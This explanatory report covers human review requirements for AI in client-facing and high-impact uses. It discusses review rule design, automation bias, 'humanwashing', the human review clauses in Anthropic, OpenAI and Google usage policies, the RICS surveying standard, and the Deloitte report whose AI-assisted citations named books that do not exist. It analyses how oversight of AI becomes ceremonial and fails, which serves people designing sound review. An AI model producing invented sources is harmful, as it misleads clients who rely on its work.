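# Human review requirements for AI in client-facing and high-impact uses

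## What a human review requirement consists of

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must check what an AI system has produced or decided. Such rules appear in statutes, professional codes, contracts and company policies. Some cover material for clients or the public, such as a property valuation, a news summary or a court filing. Others cover decisions about an individual, such as a dismissal or a prescription. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions. The review required can range from a single click to a professional working through the evidence again.

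When a customer writes to her bank to dispute a fee, an AI system may draft the reply. NatWest Group, a large British bank, reported in July 2025 that its newest AI models were helping to sort complaints and draft letters to customers. In February 2026 it credited AI tools with saving more than 70,000 hours in its retail business, through call summaries and simpler complaint responses. A bank that works this way has to decide who reviews the draft, when, and how closely.

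General law partly defines what human review requires. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British banks, and its *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require a bank to investigate a complaint "competently, diligently and impartially", then assess fairly whether to uphold it and what redress to offer. The bank has that duty whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms, advises firms in *How to settle complaints* to check that they have understood the complaint. Both documents set standards for handling the complaint as a whole, so a rule about checking AI drafts has to be more specific.

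### The six parts of a rule

Six parts are enough to describe any such rule. The right-hand column shows how an imagined bank might fill them in.

| Part | What it settles | A possible rule for complaint letters |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that brings the duty into force: the field, the audience or the effect on a person | Any AI-drafted letter that rejects a complaint or offers money |
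| Reviewer | Who checks, with what training and authority | A complaints handler who can change the outcome |
| Timing | Before release or after it | Before the letter leaves the bank |
| Standard | How closely the reviewer must look | Read the complaint and the account records as well as the draft |
| Record | What stays on file | The handler's name, the changes made, the reasons for the result |
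| Exceptions and penalties | When the check may lapse, and what follows a breach | Simple acknowledgements go out unread; the bank reopens any case that a handler failed to check |

Review requirements tend to apply where the stakes are higher. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", specifications that let a software agent work through a task without step-by-step prompting. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly where an action is destructive, financial, external or in a live system. Engineers chose to include these checks without any legal requirement. The same reasoning would lead to a check on a letter to a customer about money, because it is both financial and external.

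The greatest burden of a review requirement is the time it takes. Pre-release review, a check before the output reaches the client or the public, uses up some of the time available before any existing deadline. For example, the FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* generally require a final response to complaints about payment services and electronic money within 15 business days.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a logged review may be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a harmful result. It uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening actual control. A note of what the handler compared and why she agreed is better evidence of a review than a tick and a timestamp, which show only that someone opened the file.

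A rule may make exceptions by exempting a whole category of output, by allowing waivers (formal permission to skip a required safeguard in a given case), or by letting the system act alone once it has met set conditions. Penalties may fall on the individual reviewer or on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system in its work rather than the company that built it.

### In, on and over the loop

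People usually describe the timing of human review in terms of loops. A human in the loop approves each output or decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts by itself and can intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by asking whether the process would still produce a result without them. If it would produce nothing, the person is in the loop. If it would still produce results, and the person could only have stopped or changed them, the person is on the loop. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, however routine signing has become. Suppose instead that the bank's system sends each letter after an hour unless a handler objects. The handler may see the same letters on the same screen, but she is now on the loop, because the letters go out even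 if she is at lunch. A well-known scale of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as though one were only slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of kind, and for a review requirement they are surely right, because a result that needs approval is held when the reviewer does nothing, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead.

A person over the loop is less directly involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines this person as someone who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. At the bank, this might be the head of complaints, who approves the tool for fee disputes and reads a monthly report on how many decisions the ombudsman overturned.

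Sampling review, in which a person checks only a share of outputs, usually happens after the outputs have taken effect. A bank that reviews its customer letters this way can improve later letters, but it cannot help a customer who has already received a bad one. Baum and Laux point out that the delay itself is not the problem. A bank that holds the day's letters for a batch check at five o'clock can still stop any of them before they go out.

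Darapaneni and colleagues associate each position with a different failure. In their account, people who approve every item may start rubber-stamping once volumes rise, people who monitor may lose attention, and people who oversee from above may discover harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the three positions according to the stakes.

AI systems also differ in where their output goes. A client-facing system sends its output directly to a customer, client or patient, while a decision-support tool gives a score, draft or recommendation to a person who then decides. NatWest's digital assistant Cora is client-facing because it talks to customers itself. The same model can fall into either category, depending on the workflow. The complaint-drafting system is decision support as long as a handler settles the outcome, but it would become client-facing if the bank let it send its responses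 directly to customers.

Policymakers don't always think client-facing AI needs more checking. The British government's 2023 white paper on AI described chatbots as having little need for human oversight and contrasted them with medical triage, where the system makes recommendations to a person. Little oversight is reasonable when a chatbot answers questions about opening hours, but much less so when it wrongly tells a customer she has missed the deadline to complain.

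### What separates meaningful review from a formality

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, contrasts this with "ceremonial" review, meaning formal sign-off. A substantive reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. *LAAF* warns that item-by-item approval becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently enough. Language models write fluently even when they get the facts wrong, so the second condition applies to nearly every letter in the bank's queue.

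The cause of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Darapaneni and colleagues describe research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. The countermeasures they list include asking reviewers for an independent judgement before showing them the machine's, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. At the bank, the first of these would mean that the handler reads the complaint and decides roughly what the answer should be before opening the draft.

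Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the reviewer's task into conditions that can fail separately. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also have the skill and authority to act, and a workable action must be open to her. For example, a handler who sees the draft letter but not the table of fees lacks the information to check it, and one who spots a wrong fee but needs two managers' consent to change the letter lacks the authority to correct it. Darapaneni and colleagues add a condition that is easy to miss when the reviewer has formal authority, which is that overriding the machine must not damage her career, as it will where the employer measures only how many cases are closed.

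Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lending agent that sends a human reviewer about 300 proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, the reviewer would have 96 seconds for each. A reviewer probably could not read a complaint, an account history and a draft letter in that time, let alone disagree with the draft.

Being in the loop therefore does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every item is a necessary step in the process but does not oversee it. A supervisor on the loop who has the training and the means to intervene may protect people better. They also see a problem in asking one person to both work in the process and oversee it, because the handler who uses the drafting tool all day is part of what she is supposed to judge. Where nobody else can take over the checking, they suggest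 that someone independent should at least review the overall pattern.

### Why rules ask for a person

How strict a review should be depends on its purpose, which lawmakers often don't state. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human in the loop might fill. Most public debate is about three of them: catching errors, keeping someone accountable and respecting the person affected.

Human reviewers may need to catch several kinds of error. A draft letter may have a fact wrong. It may be right in general but wrong for this customer, who missed a payment because she was in hospital. Or the system may treat one group of customers worse than another. A handler with the customer's file can find the first two problems but will probably never see the third, because handlers read letters one at a time and bias shows up across thousands of them. Finding it requires someone who examines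 aggregate results. Errors also remain after human review. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit of Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which found an error rate of 93% in accusations made without human involvement and 44% in those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but 44% is still a very high error rate.

Accountability requires a named person who had real power over the result. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame, which protects the system and those who built or bought it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John McCain*, a destroyer that collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without realising it. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then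 committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. A complaints handler who signs three hundred letters a day is in a similar position, though the stakes are lower.

Respect for the person affected is another reason to require human review, and it calls for a different kind of review. The strong version of the argument is that letting a machine decide a serious matter treats a human being as an object, and that having any human decide instead is enough to fix this. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human reviewer matters because she considers the particular circumstances and lets the customer respond. This kind of review has to involve the customer's own case and the customer's account of it. It need not come before release, though, since an appeal to someone who listens and gives reasons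 might serve as well.

A form of review that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. Checking one letter in twenty may be a good way to find a recurring fault, but it means that no person reads the complaints of the other nineteen customers. And if the system comes to make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, catching errors becomes a weaker reason for review, while respect remains as strong a reason as before.

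### The "humanwashing" criticism and the reply to it

Since the purposes differ so much, saying that a system has a "human in the loop" conveys very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that companies and commentators exploit this. Humanwashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look safe without disclosing what the human does or whether it helps. They quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", in which the human contributes "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. Where a legal rule applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone, a company can also benefit from claiming that a person took part.

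They also object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In the control engineering of the 1970s and 1980s, a loop was a circuit that carried information in from sensors and instructions back out to motors, with an operator somewhere on the path. A system that rejects a complaint has no such return path, so the phrase suggests a control that may not exist. They would have readers ask whether a claim of human involvement concerns the system's training or its live decisions, what effect the person has on those decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. Where the person has no evident effect, they would presume humanwashing.

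Crootof and colleagues share much of the diagnosis, and mock what they call the "slap a human in it" strategy. They propose better rules that say what the human is there to do and regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the design of the screen, the training and the workload. Gaube and colleagues supply a form for specifying the oversight role. It has spaces for who oversees the system and with what authority, which signals they watch and how often, how they decide, what reasons they record and how they can intervene. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people held the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other, a gap that the phrase "human in the loop" would have hidden. This was the designers' own trial, and it tested whether the form was usable, not whether oversight improved.

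Precision therefore answers the charge of vagueness quite well. If a policy says "A complaints handler reads the customer's letter and the account record before release, and notes her reasons", an auditor can check that claim and a customer can dispute it. Precision is a weaker answer to Ben Green, a critic on whom Wilson and colleagues draw. He doubts that people can oversee algorithms effectively and fears that oversight rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems. If he is right, a bank could follow every line of its policy and still send wrong letters. It would take experiments to learn how often he is right, but a rule can at least address the crudest cause of failure, which is too little time for review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, and a bank could apply the idea by setting a minimum number of minutes for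 a handler to review each letter.

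## AI developers' usage policies: when customers must add a human reviewer

AI developers can require human review by contract, so a bank that uses a developer's model to draft complaint letters may have to provide it even if no regulator is involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respectively, each publish a usage policy listing prohibited uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. All three policies have a clause on human review, but only Anthropic's specifies what the review must consist of.

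### Anthropic: a qualified person, before delivery

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers to add a human reviewer when their use involves a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in one of eleven fields: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The definitions include routine decisions. Employment covers setting a worker's shifts as well as hiring and dismissal, and credit covers reducing an existing limit. Anthropic announced the current policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary on the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

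Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation. Anthropic defines a qualified person as "someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", with a licence where the law requires one. The clause sets no minimum time for the review and requires no record of it.

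The policy also makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of what the customer delivers or decides. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) put that responsibility on the business. The newer wording ensures that a named person is accountable for the result, but an overloaded reviewer could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

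The individual must be told clearly that AI helped to produce the advice or decision, though the customer need not name Anthropic or Claude.

Anthropic exempts several kinds of work that resemble those requiring review. Customers may use Claude without human review to explain what a law says in general, to help someone understand a decision that a qualified person has already given them, or to do internal research that is not itself the final recommendation. Most of the bank's complaint letters would also be exempt, because refunding a disputed fee is not a decision about a loan, a credit score or an investment. If the bank also cut the customer's overdraft limit in the same letter, a qualified person would have to review that decision.

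More unusually, the system may act alone when the result is wholly favourable to the individual. Where the law permits, Claude's recommendation can lead directly to paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, or granting a healthcare service or public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and loan approvals still need review. This exception makes sense if review exists to protect the individual, which is the aim Anthropic gives, but it doesn't protect the insurer or taxpayer who pays for a mistaken approval. Reviewers also won't see these approvals, so it will be harder for them to notice when similar applicants get different answers.

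For hardware that can injure people, such as vehicles, presses and drug pumps, Anthropic accepts human supervision without approval of each action (a "human on the loop"), presumably because nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits such as speed or dose regardless of the model's output, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if the connection drops.

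### Business customers and journalists

Anthropic has changed its rules on which customers need a human reviewer. An early version of its usage policy required one only for businesses giving legal, medical or financial advice to consumers. By June 2024 the requirement covered seven fields, and "a qualified professional in that field" had to review the content or decision before it was disseminated or finalised. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses.

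The current policy no longer contains that limit. Review depends on whether an individual receives advice or is the subject of a decision. In 2025, a company that sold employers a tool for ranking job applicants could have argued that it was exempt because its output went to another business. Ranking candidates now triggers review regardless of who reads the ranking. Business work that neither advises a specific individual nor makes a decision about one, such as a market analysis for a manufacturer, remains outside the rule.

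Anthropic no longer includes journalism in its list of uses that require human review. The 2024 list included the automatic generation and publication of media content, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude* still reported journalism among the fields in the September 2025 version. A publisher that posts summaries written by Claude therefore has no specific duty to Anthropic to review them first, though its own newsroom rules may require it. Anthropic's general ban on disseminating misleading information still applies.

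### OpenAI: licensed advice and high-stakes actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, deal with advice and action in separate clauses.

OpenAI's customers may not build or offer AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes the previous wording, which prohibited the "provision" of such advice. Rumours followed that ChatGPT would stop discussing medical and legal matters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that OpenAI denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed. The new wording makes it clearer that the duty to involve a professional falls on whoever supplies the tool, not on a person who asks ChatGPT about her own lease.

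OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". It could mean that a lawyer reads every answer, or that a lawyer helped design the tool and reads a sample each week. The clause also applies only where the law requires a license to give the advice, which varies by jurisdiction.

OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Its *Usage policies* (2025) had referred to high-stakes "decisions". "Actions" also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. The broader term suits AI agents, which can file a form or move money as well as recommend doing so. OpenAI names twelve sensitive areas, including housing, employment, insurance, medicine and law, but introduces them with "such as", so other areas may also count. The bank's refund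 decisions, which mostly fall outside Anthropic's definitions, might well count as "financial activities" here. The clause doesn't specify who must review, how closely, or whether checking a sample would be enough.

### Google: supervision of harmful decisions

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) has the narrowest clause. In high-risk domains, it bars customers from automating decisions that materially harm someone's rights unless there is "human supervision". It doesn't cover decisions that benefit the person, or advice that doesn't amount to a decision. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", so a human on the loop would arguably satisfy Google's clause, whereas Anthropic's requires a human in the loop.

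Google has a separate policy for a set of health models that it offers to developers. The *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* lists automated decisions in healthcare, insurance and other fields among its prohibited uses, with no exception for supervised decisions. The item appears under a heading about content intended to mislead, so it is unclear whether the policy bans all such decisions.

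The table compares what triggers human involvement in seven fields.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Advice on a person's rights or legal matter; documents for her to sign or file; recommended outcomes of civil cases | Tools giving tailored advice that requires a licence; high-stakes actions such as submissions | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights |
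| Health | Diagnosis, treatment, dose, reading of symptoms or test results; triage priority and eligibility for care | Licensed advice; high-stakes medical actions | As for law; separate policy for health models |
| Finance | Personal investment or tax advice; loan decisions and credit scores | Licensed advice; high-stakes financial and credit actions | As for law |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation, except wholly favourable claims and coverage decisions | High-stakes actions | As for law |
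| Employment | Screening, hiring, pay, shifts, evaluation, discipline and dismissal | High-stakes actions | As for law |
| Housing | Rental and purchase applications, ending a tenancy, eviction, foreclosure | High-stakes actions | As for law |
| Journalism | Not listed since the 2026 version | Not listed | Not listed |

### One chatbot under three policies

Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot for tenants. A tenant uploads her lease and a notice giving her two weeks to leave, then asks whether she has to go. The chatbot replies that the notice is invalid and that she should stay.

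If the chatbot runs on Claude, a qualified person must review each answer before the tenant sees it, because the answer advises an individual on her legal rights. The reviewer needs a licence if local law requires one for such advice. The start-up must tell the tenant that AI helped to produce the answer and, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, that she is talking to an AI system. The review makes instant replies impossible. A housing lawyer who needs ten minutes for each answer can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so the start-up would operate more like a small law practice that uses AI to draft quickly.

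It could avoid this by limiting the chatbot to general information. The chatbot could explain the notice periods in the tenant's state without review, but it would need human review to apply them to her letter or draft a reply for her to sign.

If the start-up uses an OpenAI model, it must involve a licensed lawyer wherever local law allows only lawyers to give tailored legal advice. Having a lawyer read each answer would be safest, but the start-up could argue that a lawyer who wrote the chatbot's guidance and checks a sample of conversations is "appropriate involvement". It could not advertise the chatbot as a qualified lawyer, because OpenAI prohibits any suggestion that the AI itself holds professional credentials. If the chatbot also files the tenant's defence with a court, the high-stakes clause would require a human to review the filing. It is unclear whether the tenant's own click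 on "submit" would count as that review, and the tenant is the person least able to spot a legal mistake.

With a Google model, the clause on automated decisions probably does not apply, because the chatbot only advises the tenant, who makes the decision. Google would object if the start-up made misleading claims about the chatbot's legal expertise in order to deceive, but an honest chatbot that gives poor advice seems to break neither rule. If the landlord used the same model to reject rental applications automatically, however, Google's clause would probably require human supervision, and Anthropic and OpenAI would also require human review.

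So the same product may need a professional to check every answer, an unspecified amount of professional help, or no reviewer, depending on which model the start-up buys. A start-up that found a reviewer too expensive could change supplier, but the law on who may give legal advice would still apply.

### Passing the duty down the supply chain

Deployers often have no direct dealings with the developer. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products built on Claude. OpenAI's *Service terms* make anyone who builds a customised version of ChatGPT responsible for its compliance with the usage policies. Marks & Clerk warn that a company running a chatbot on Claude may be exposed to what its users do, and advise it to consider whether its terms of use cover this.

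Intermediaries also republish the policies, and their copies can go out of date. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to law firms, lists an early version of Anthropic's policy among its third-party restrictions. That version requires human review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, so a customer who relied on it would miss eight of the eleven fields in the current policy, including employment and housing.

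The policies also do not specify which company must supply the reviewer when one sells an AI tool to another. If a software firm sells a tenant-advice tool built on Claude to a housing charity, both are users of Claude as Anthropic uses the term. The firm may assume that the charity's advisers check the answers, while the charity assumes that the firm's lawyers have done so. The firm and the charity could prevent this by naming the reviewer in their contract.

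### What developers can see and enforce

A developer can monitor the text that goes into and comes out of its model, but it usually can't see what the customer does with the output. To the developer, a draft that a lawyer will correct may look identical to one that goes straight to the tenant. None of the three policies requires the customer to keep or submit evidence of its reviews.

OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval after submitting an application for review. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review.

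This kind of monitoring works best on misuse that leaves a pattern in the traffic. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning after more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 suspicious requests in two days. Anthropic blocked four accounts that it linked to Russian state media, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. There appears to be no public case of any of the three developers penalising a customer for failing to provide a human reviewer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this total does not show whether any were banned for lacking a reviewer.

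Anthropic may sanction a customer by warning it or by slowing, limiting, suspending or terminating its access. OpenAI may also withdraw access, subject to appeal. Losing access could end the business of a start-up whose only product runs on one model. These sanctions don't compensate the tenant who stayed in her flat on bad advice. She could report the answer to Anthropic, which invites reports of inaccurate or harmful outputs, but she may not know that Claude produced it, because the start-up doesn't have to name the model.

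Lawyers who commented on OpenAI's 2025 wording saw it mainly as a way to manage liability. Baker Donelson described the revisions as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were shifting the burden to users. Protecting the developers in this way seems to be what the clauses do most reliably. Although careful customers will follow them because the contract requires it, careless ones have little reason to fear discovery until something goes wrong in public.

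Developers could check their customers more than they do. Anthropic runs verification programmes for some customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI requires prior approval for national security work and for services that resell direct access to its models. Neither company's policy includes a similar check on customers who give legal or medical advice. Such a check could establish who the reviewer is, their qualifications and how many answers they must read each day.

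## Client reports: the surveyors' standard and the Deloitte refund

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs, has made human review of AI part of its professional rules. A professional body like RICS knows who its members are and can discipline them, whereas AI developers rarely know who reviews their models' output. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the standard, which has bound members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. Where the standard conflicts with local law, the law prevails, and the surveyor must record the conflict and report it to RICS.

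### Which uses of AI count

RICS uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, which a member may replace with something as good or better. The operative duties in this standard all use "must", though surveyors remain free not to use AI at all, as Ward notes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (2026). Advice phrased with "should" appears in the supporting material. For example, RICS's *AVMs*, a case study on automated valuation models, says these models should support a valuation, not replace it, in high-risk work such as lending decisions.

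The duties apply only when an AI output has a "material impact" on the surveying service, which depends on whether the output can influence the service and what kind of influence it has. Pullinger and Rowlands give as examples a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on in a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate. Under the guidance in RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, using AI to book meeting rooms falls outside the test, but customer-service chatbots and AI-written emails to clients may fall within it.

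The surveyor or firm first judges whether an AI tool's impact is material, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision. Anyone who judges the impact material must record that decision and the reasons for it. The standard doesn't require a record of the opposite decision, which is a serious gap because a firm that wrongly treats a tool as clerical may have nothing on file to examine.

### The written decision on reliability

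A surveyor must decide whether each material output is reliable, using what RICS calls professional judgement (knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism). An "appropriately qualified and named surveyor" must put the decision in writing, or supervise its writing, and accept responsibility for the output's use. RICS wants a named surveyor partly for accountability and partly so that someone can explain the decision later.

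Before using an AI system, firms must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job, considering the alternatives, the risk of error and the environmental impact. They must also question the supplier in writing beforehand about matters such as training data and liability, and record any gaps in the answers as risks. Firms must keep a register of the AI systems they use, train the staff involved at least once a year and review a risk register every quarter.

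Before a firm uses AI on a client's work, it must tell the client in writing when and for what purpose it will do so. The terms of engagement must also explain how to contest the use of AI, seek redress and opt out, "if at all", and give any available details of insurance cover. A firm can therefore refuse an opt-out, provided it says so. RICS's *Client information note* adds that clients may ask for the firm's decisions about reliability. Most clients won't think to ask, but one who suspects a mistake can find out what concerns the surveyor had when signing.

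### One valuation, and two thousand

Suppose a mortgage lender asks a surveyor to value a two-bedroom flat. Her firm's automated valuation model estimates £310,000 from comparable sales, past transactions and the flat's characteristics, and gives the estimate a high confidence rating. A language model summarises the lease. Both outputs are material, because the valuation may depend on them. The firm has already told the lender about both tools in its terms of engagement. If the lease contains confidential information, the firm needs express written consent from the people affected before uploading it.

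The surveyor inspects the flat and finds damp in the rear bedroom. Models of this kind typically don't account for a property's condition. Her written decision on the estimate might read as follows.

| What the decision must cover | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The flat is in average condition and the recorded floor area is correct |
| Key concerns, including the underlying data | The model has no information on condition; only three flats in the block have sold recently |
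| The reason for each concern | There is damp in the rear bedroom; with so few sales, one unusual price could distort the estimate |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A repair estimate; a comparison with recent sales in neighbouring blocks |
| Effect on reliability, and conclusion | Usable as a cross-check on the value before repairs, but not as the valuation itself |

She then values the flat at £285,000 from her own comparables. The standard doesn't require her to reach her own figure before seeing the model's.

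The lease summary is harder to judge on its own. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for RICS, warn that such a summary can miss how an unusual service charge clause affects the client. The surveyor will find the omission only by reading the lease. If she then concludes that the summary is unfit for its purpose, she must tell the lender so in writing, with her reasons, even though she no longer needs the summary.

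RICS lets firms review automated or high-volume outputs by sampling. If the firm runs its model on 2,000 remortgages, it need not write a decision about each estimate, but it must check random samples at regular intervals. It remains accountable for every estimate, checked or not. The standard sets no sample size and doesn't say what a firm must do when a sample turns up an error. If a fault affected 20 of the 2,000 estimates, a sample of 100 would contain one of them on average, and the other 19 would stand unless someone looked for them.

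More specific guidance for valuers may follow. RICS planned to consult on it in the second quarter of 2026 and publish it later that year, according to its *AI in real estate valuation*.

### American accountants: the same duty without the form

Sawhney and colleagues describe the written decision as an existing professional duty applied to a new kind of input. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) relies on the existing duty alone. Its code of conduct allows members to take on only work they can complete competently and with due professional care. *Accounting ethics in the age of AI*, a Journal of Accountancy article by a member of the AICPA's ethics staff, applies this rule to AI. Before relying on a tool, an accountant should consider whether she understands its strengths, limits and risks for the task. She remains responsible for the final work, whoever built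 the tool.

The article suggests that reviewers ask, for example, whether the output contradicts other evidence and what assumptions the system is making. An accountant who checks an AI-drafted memo thoroughly but does not record the check could still satisfy the duty of due care, whereas a surveyor who did the same with a material output would breach the RICS standard.

The accountants' approach avoids arguments about a threshold, because due care applies to a footnote as much as to an opinion. But a client or regulator will find it harder to establish afterwards whether anyone took care. Clients may also be told less about AI. The AICPA's confidentiality rule can require their consent before an accountant enters their information into a tool, but the article otherwise presents openness about AI as a way to strengthen trust.

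### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

Deloitte used AI at two stages, according to its letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). With DEWR's agreement, it first used a ChatGPT-based tool on DEWR's systems to help analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house system, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations.

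DEWR's staff looked at the footnotes shortly before delivery. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems on 1 July 2025. She had noticed a stray space in the web link in footnote 47, but in the final report, dated 4 July, footnote 48 cited a book that does not exist.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the false references, according to Storyboard18. On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* raised the problems with DEWR and Deloitte. Deloitte's report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them in six footnotes, and she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented, and one by Terry Carney was cited under the wrong title.

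Deloitte replied the same day that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, and supplied replacements. It swapped Adams's supposed article on social security for a real one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner and a second source by other authors. Finding a new source after publication does not show that the original claim was based on a source.

Five days later the journalist raised errors in the body of the report. The report quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words. It also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the citation for an unrelated migration case. DEWR's staff also checked the references one by one and marked dozens for review, though some had only a wrong date.

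On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI tools had produced the faulty citations, and that it had informed DEWR of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed the second claim in a letter that DEWR (2025) released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid the money. The refund was about 22% of the price.

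Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, and DEWR published it on 3 October. In the methodology, Deloitte now disclosed the code-analysis tool that DEWR had approved. Its covering letter listed no similar disclosure about the tools that had produced the false citations. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The corrections were incomplete, and DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

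Deloitte also changed its account of its review. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but missed others. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to DEWR to apologise and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

### Which RICS steps would have caught the errors

Applying the RICS standard to the Deloitte report is a useful test, because anyone who looked up the report's sources could easily have found the errors. However, the standard does not cover reviews of welfare systems, and it was not in force when Deloitte delivered the report.

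The first obstacle would have been the standard's materiality threshold. The summary of the court case would clearly count as material, since the report relied on it. The citations are less clear, because a firm that saw them as a "publishing related" task might well have decided that the standard did not apply. It would then have had no duty to check them or to record why it had decided this. On the facts described in the letters, I think that decision would have been a mistake, because Deloitte asked the tools to complete the citations as well as format them.

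 Readers use citations to judge whether an opinion has support, so an invented one is more than a formatting fault.

Random sampling would have had a good chance of exposing the problem. Deloitte's first letter corrected 11 footnotes, and the final report had at least 141. A reviewer who looked up the sources for 20 footnotes chosen at random from 141 would have had about an 83% chance of checking at least one of those 11. Finding a single cited book that no library or publisher had a record of should have prompted her to check the rest.

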